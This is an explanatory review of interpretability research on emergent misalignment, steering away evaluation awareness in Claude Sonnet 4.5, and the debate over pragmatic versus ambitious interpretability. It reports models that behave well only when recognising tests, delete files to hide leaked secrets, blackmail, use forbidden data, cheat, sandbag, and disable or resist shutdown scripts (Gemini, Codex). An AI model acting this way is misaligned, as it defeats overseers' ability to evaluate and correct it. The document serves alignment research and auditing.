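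They suggest that fine-tuning may erode the model's earlier safety training instead of strengthening a persona. In their experiments, the models that started out best aligned worsened more. Drake and Eberstadt's measurements count against erosion as a full explanation. In Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code moved activations back towards their state before chat training by about the same amount. Only LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved them towards the persona direction, and only those models became broadly misaligned.

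*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may instead damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. As future work, the paper proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to preserve its answers in the role of many other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, it would have moved towards a harmful character even though the model could still keep characters apart.

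Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again. Rao and colleagues also found that sudden changes in the direction of the LoRA weights did not reliably accompany changes in behavior. Nadaf points out that they introduced the length difference themselves, so it does not undermine the earlier datasets. The LoRA result also concerns a different signal from the persona directions.

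*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different language model judges the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. It also says that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalizes so broadly.

### From the direction to a mechanism

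The persona account identifies a structure that fine-tuning strengthens and gives a reason for this, but it doesn't cover which components write the direction or how later components use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behavior, and that explaining this may require analyzing circuits.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the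 original model.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers. Replacing the chosen heads lowered these rates without making the answers less coherent. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the fine-tuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved these outputs from one model to another, the transferred outputs recovered 59–119% of the heads' effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

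These results suggest that the models share some components as well as a direction. But the test used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the medical model. Replacing a head's output also removes changes that reached it from earlier layers, so the fault may not have arisen in the head itself.

The responsible weights are even harder to find. When Nadaf prevented the weight updates from writing along the persona subspace, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In finished models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Training seems to activate the persona through weight changes that lie mostly outside that subspace. The heads Haseeb and Tahir identified may be part of this process, but they followed it only as far as layer 23 of 36, so their work doesn't show how the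 later layers turn a more active persona into misaligned answers.

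## Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The models in the persona experiments were misaligned because researchers had trained them to be. Before a release, developers have the different problem of finding out whether a model that behaves well in their tests will also behave well in use. In 2025, Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in scenarios where earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved. It did nothing wrong, but its replies often mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

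Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes how researchers steered the model away from recognizing that it was being tested and then repeated the tests. They believed this work was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind later made it their main example of what interpretability can do without a full account of the mechanism. They wrote that measured misalignment had dropped to 0%, and that subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness revealed a rate of roughly 8%. Both figures are in the system card, but 8% is near the top of a range and comes from one of several sets of tests.

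### Choosing what to subtract

The figures come from 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity for misconduct. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students. A compliance scan will soon reveal this, but the model can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any scenario, and it called the situation a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic had used very similar scenarios in training, so they were not new to the model. Zero cases in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of misaligned action of up to about 3%.

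The model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so the researchers could not rely on discarding the replies that mentioned one and scoring the rest. They looked for signs of recognition in the model's activations instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared the finished model with a copy from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the tests of misconduct, several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten whose activity had risen most. In the honeypots, the researchers measured features only while the model read the prompt, so the rise could not come from the model's own remarks about tests. A feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas had become less active, which suggests that training had also improved the model's behavior in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests.

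A second method exaggerates the differences between two models. It scores each possible next token by

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If a token scores 2 in the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5, setting α = 1 gives it a score of 4. The amplified model's outputs mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5's outputs had not mentioned them. Sonnet 4.5 apparently already had some tendency to mention tests in those scenarios.

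For the steering experiments, the researchers assembled 14 vectors that they had some reason to connect with recognizing tests:

- Four features from the comparison, labeled as fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety.
- Six features that they found less systematically, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream".
- Four differences between the activations at the last token of two short prompts. One pair, for example, introduced a scenario as fictional and as real.

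The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They set the strength by trial and error, looking for large effects that did not garble the output. They also left out transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsense.

### What the subtraction brought out

Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. For most of the vectors, the model then took misaligned actions in 1–5% of the honeypots or in none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Chance probably inflated that rate a little, because it is the highest of 14 results.

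Steering with ten randomly chosen features reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so strong steering does not automatically cause misconduct. The random features are a fair control for the other features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those to a common length.

The effect also depended heavily on the test.

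| Test | Replies that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 had taken misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. If the result from the most effective vector is taken at face value, recognizing tests would account for about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on sabotage. Anthropic concludes that recognition explains some of the improvement on certain tests. The DeepMind summary makes the stronger claim that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

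In a separate experiment, another model played an auditor and led Sonnet 4.5 through 50 longer scenarios. In one of them, the unsteered model refused to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". After researchers subtracted the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. Several vectors increased this kind of misconduct more than random features did. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios, but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

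### What the audit left unexplained

The audit required a control, earlier models for comparison, and vectors that made the model mention tests less. The researchers did not need to know which components detect a test or how that detection affects the model's decisions, and they state that they do not understand the mechanism. They suspect that recognizing a test simply makes ethical principles more salient to the model. They found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, but they warn that their experiments could have missed this.

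The researchers also checked whether the features matter without steering. They drew ten replies to each honeypot from the early copy of the model, because the finished one gave too few replies that didn't mention a test. Among such replies, the activity of the four features from the comparison predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The prediction was weaker still when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone. This is the audit's most direct evidence on whether the model normally uses these features, and Anthropic acknowledges that they explain only a small part of the variation.

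The vectors that made the model mention tests less also tended to make it behave worse. Recognizing a test might cause both the remarks and the good behavior. Or writing the remarks might help keep the model from misbehaving, much as the original chain of thought helped sustain refusals in Yang and colleagues' experiments. One could try to separate these explanations by blocking the remarks without steering and checking whether the model behaves worse.

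The trade secrets scenario offers some evidence that the model recognized the test without saying so. Its normal reply did not mention a test, but it deleted the files when a vector for testing was subtracted. However, the steered model deleted them without any discussion, which is unusual even for misaligned replies, and the researchers admit that steering may just have made it reason less well. Raj's controls, which included random vectors scaled to disturb a model's predictions as much as the real one, would help test that possibility.

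The vectors may represent something about ethics as well as recognition of tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behavior. That argument is weaker for the features labeled "rationalism and AI safety" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", because writing about either subject is largely about how one ought to behave.

Other work shows that a vector can have effects its label does not suggest. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that vectors for traits such as openness, which have no explicit tie to refusal, can interfere with a model's safety training. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) reports that steering along a vector between an automated grader and a human one changed the model's personality broadly. The words that the vector promoted, mostly about code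 and computers at one end and warmth at the other, did not help to predict those changes. A commenter on the post guessed that the model had learned to associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so steering it away from human graders also steered it away from those traits.

The audit also doesn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 infers that it is in a test. When researchers asked it directly, it was not especially good at telling tests from real use compared with earlier models, so training may have made the recognition more prominent without making it more accurate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that in open models, recognition depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this recognition even in capable models. If Sonnet 4.5 works similarly,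 adding realistic detail to a honeypot would not help much when the task is odd.

### Later tests of the method

The best evidence for this use of steering comes from a model whose behavior outside tests was already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in evaluations than in deployment. When they steered it during evaluations, it behaved as it did in deployment. They made the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the habit itself. The experiment shows that steering can undo a behavior that depends on recognizing tests. Because type hints have no moral content, it does not show whether the same vector would also weaken a model's ethics directly.

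Anthropic used the method again in 2026, according to a later system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The most effective vector raised misaligned behavior above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Random controls had much smaller effects. The researchers also used a model trained to answer questions about activations. By this measure, the unsteered model very often recognized a blackmail scenario as a test without saying so, and steering substantially reduced this.

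The UK AI Security Institute's transparency team then repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open model, and the results from its control vectors were less reassuring. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary (Smith), describes a control vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail anyone and often remarked that it was in an evaluation. Some effects also reversed as the steering became stronger.

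This may be less damaging than it sounds, because the shelf vector changed how often the model mentioned an evaluation. It may also have affected the model's recognition of the evaluation, which could still drive the behavior. The UK team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect. But the result undermines the argument that a vector is unlikely to carry ethical content if its two prompts contain none, since a vector made from two sentences about a bookshelf affected blackmail.

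Suppressing test recognition does not always make a model behave worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that suppression made some open models safer and others more harmful. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished test framings from deployment framings fairly well, even in new wordings. Steering along it changed the model's deliberate underperformance by less than two percentage points, no more than steering along random directions did. But the model was instructed to underperform, so it may not have needed to recognize a test first. The author also suspects that the steering was too weak.

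Auditors now have other ways to look for a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases of such recognition, which other methods corroborated.

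It is easier to detect that a model recognizes a test than to measure how that recognition affects its behavior. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (late 2026), a judge model linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the behavior changed, or even in which direction. The 43% rate is compatible with a model that behaves almost identically outside tests and with one that behaves much worse.

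A prompt can sometimes provide such an estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This method avoids the side effects of a steering vector because it doesn't alter the activations directly, but the line may have acted as a hint to behave. The test also covered only one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

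The most direct remedy for evaluation awareness is a test that the model cannot recognize as a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company. The models, including Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably tell these scenarios from real deployment. An auditor who has such tests has less need to steer the model.

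### The case for incomplete understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. The team thinks interpretability's practical successes so far have come from a useful but highly incomplete understanding. In its view, networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy rules that researchers have made little progress on.

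The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why it changed its approach. It spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately from few features, and now thinks it learned little from measuring that accuracy. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

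The team counts the Sonnet 4.5 audit as another such result, because sparse features did not beat vectors made by subtracting one short prompt from another. In the longer scenarios, two vectors increased several kinds of misconduct, one of each type. Researchers had put far more effort into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. But the audit also shows that sparse autoencoders are valuable for finding things nobody was looking for, and the DeepMind team agrees. The feature for fake or suspicious content came from a comparison that did not start with any hypothesis about tests.

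The team classifies the audit as using a model's internals for control and does not present it as an example of understanding. Its standard for understanding is close to new prediction, since it requires nontrivial, falsifiable predictions that come true.

One of its own investigations, for example, studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved a series of math problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, stating the priority clearly should fix the problem, whereas a model trying to survive might still resist. With the clearer prompt, Gemini always complied. The team had explained something important about the model without looking at its activations. The explanation did not fully apply to some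 of OpenAI's Codex models, which other researchers found occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

### Control without a warning

Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argues that we need to know why a method works to know when it will stop working. Gao compares controlling a model without this knowledge to fixing broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs again. Someone who understands the fault can tell which later changes will bring it back. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually. Gao also thinks advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, which makes knowledge that carries over to new models more valuable.

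The audit could fail in this way if a future model recognized tests through some variable that the 14 vectors barely affect. Subtracting the vectors might then stop the model from mentioning tests but not from recognizing them, and the audit would return a reassuring 0%. A commenter on Gao's essay adds that using a signal can make it less reliable, because training a model against what an interpretability tool detects rewards the model for hiding it. If developers trained a model until its steered version behaved well, they might only teach it to represent tests differently.

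Gao's other argument concerns hypotheses that we can't tell apart from behavior alone, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares testing behavior to adding print statements to a program, each of which reveals a little, whereas a debugger can expose many wrong assumptions at once. The audit had this problem, because its steering results are consistent both with a model that takes more care when it recognizes a test and with a vector that directly weakens the model's ethics. Tracing how recognizing a test affects the model's decisions might settle which explanation is right.

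The shelf vector supports the first half of Gao's argument, that steering fails in ways its users did not foresee. The evidence is weaker for the second half, that mechanistic work on large models can warn of such failures. Among the cases so far, Shi's account of why edited facts fail in two-hop questions comes closest to doing this, but it is far from complete.

### Objections to both sides

Another commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full human understanding is attainable, because a model contains too much detail for one person to hold. Answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the model that would invalidate the answer. A less certain answer could still be more robust than what pragmatic methods provide, but the commenter finds that self-repair and components that work against the right answer make such answers hard to get in practice.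 If the ambitious program aims only for these less certain answers, it is unclear how it differs from the pragmatic one.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao already concedes much of this. He says that full understanding might not be possible and has no watertight definition, but thinks it is worth pursuing because the benefits would be so large. Researchers can measure progress without reaching the goal. For instance, they could replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs as well. Gao worries that stricter measures make results look less impressive, so researchers have little incentive to adopt them.

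The DeepMind team faced the opposite criticism, that choosing research by its expected use deters the most important discoveries. A commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. The team accepts that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. But they think interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it, and they recommend checking such a project against a concrete task after a few weeks. Other commenters defended the team, replying that most progress is incremental.

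A critic raised a different objection in 2026, arguing that pragmatic interpretability judges work both by what researchers learn about a model and by how much they improve a practical result, and that the second standard displaces the first. Studying a model's internals is slower than prompting it, yet has to beat prompting on the same task. Projects survive if they improve the practical result, whether or not anyone learns anything. The critic's example is the method of describing activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the describing model may infer things the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to the description.

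The DeepMind team's rules allow the first score, because a confirmed prediction about a model counts as a result even when it has no immediate use. But researchers may stop making such predictions because a practical score is easier to report.

### Facts, words and research time

The most important disagreement is factual. Gao expects that if we know the mechanism, we will have warning before control fails. Researchers could test this on models whose deployment behavior they know, like the one Hua et al. trained. One group of forecasters would get only the results of steering experiments, and another would also get an account of the circuit. Both groups would predict the new scenarios in which steering would fail to reproduce the deployment behavior. If the second group did no better, Gao's case for studying mechanisms would be much weaker. What the subtraction changed in Sonnet 4.5 is also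 a factual question.

The two sides hardly disagree about whether the audit amounts to understanding, since Anthropic says it does not know the mechanism and the DeepMind team calls the work control. The argument about "full" understanding is more about what the term means. The commenter means that a person can answer any question about the model with confidence, while Gao means a direction of progress, towards simpler circuits that survive stricter tests. The commenter could be right that the first is impossible, and Gao could still be right that the second is worthwhile.

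How researchers should divide their time depends partly on forecasts. The DeepMind team thinks advanced AI may arrive fairly soon and the first dangerous systems will resemble today's models, which favors methods that already work. Gao expects those systems to differ more from today's models, which favors knowledge that might still apply to later models. Neither side wants the other to stop. The commenter who considers full understanding unattainable likes most of the ambitious projects and suspects the disagreement has little effect on what anyone should do.

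The criticism about the two scores also concerns research time, but auditors can act on it now. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic published both the effect of steering and the weak relation between the features and unsteered behavior. The DeepMind summary repeats only the 8% figure for steering. Anyone deciding how far to trust the next audit needs the result about unsteered behavior at least as much as the one about steering, because people will use the unsteered model.
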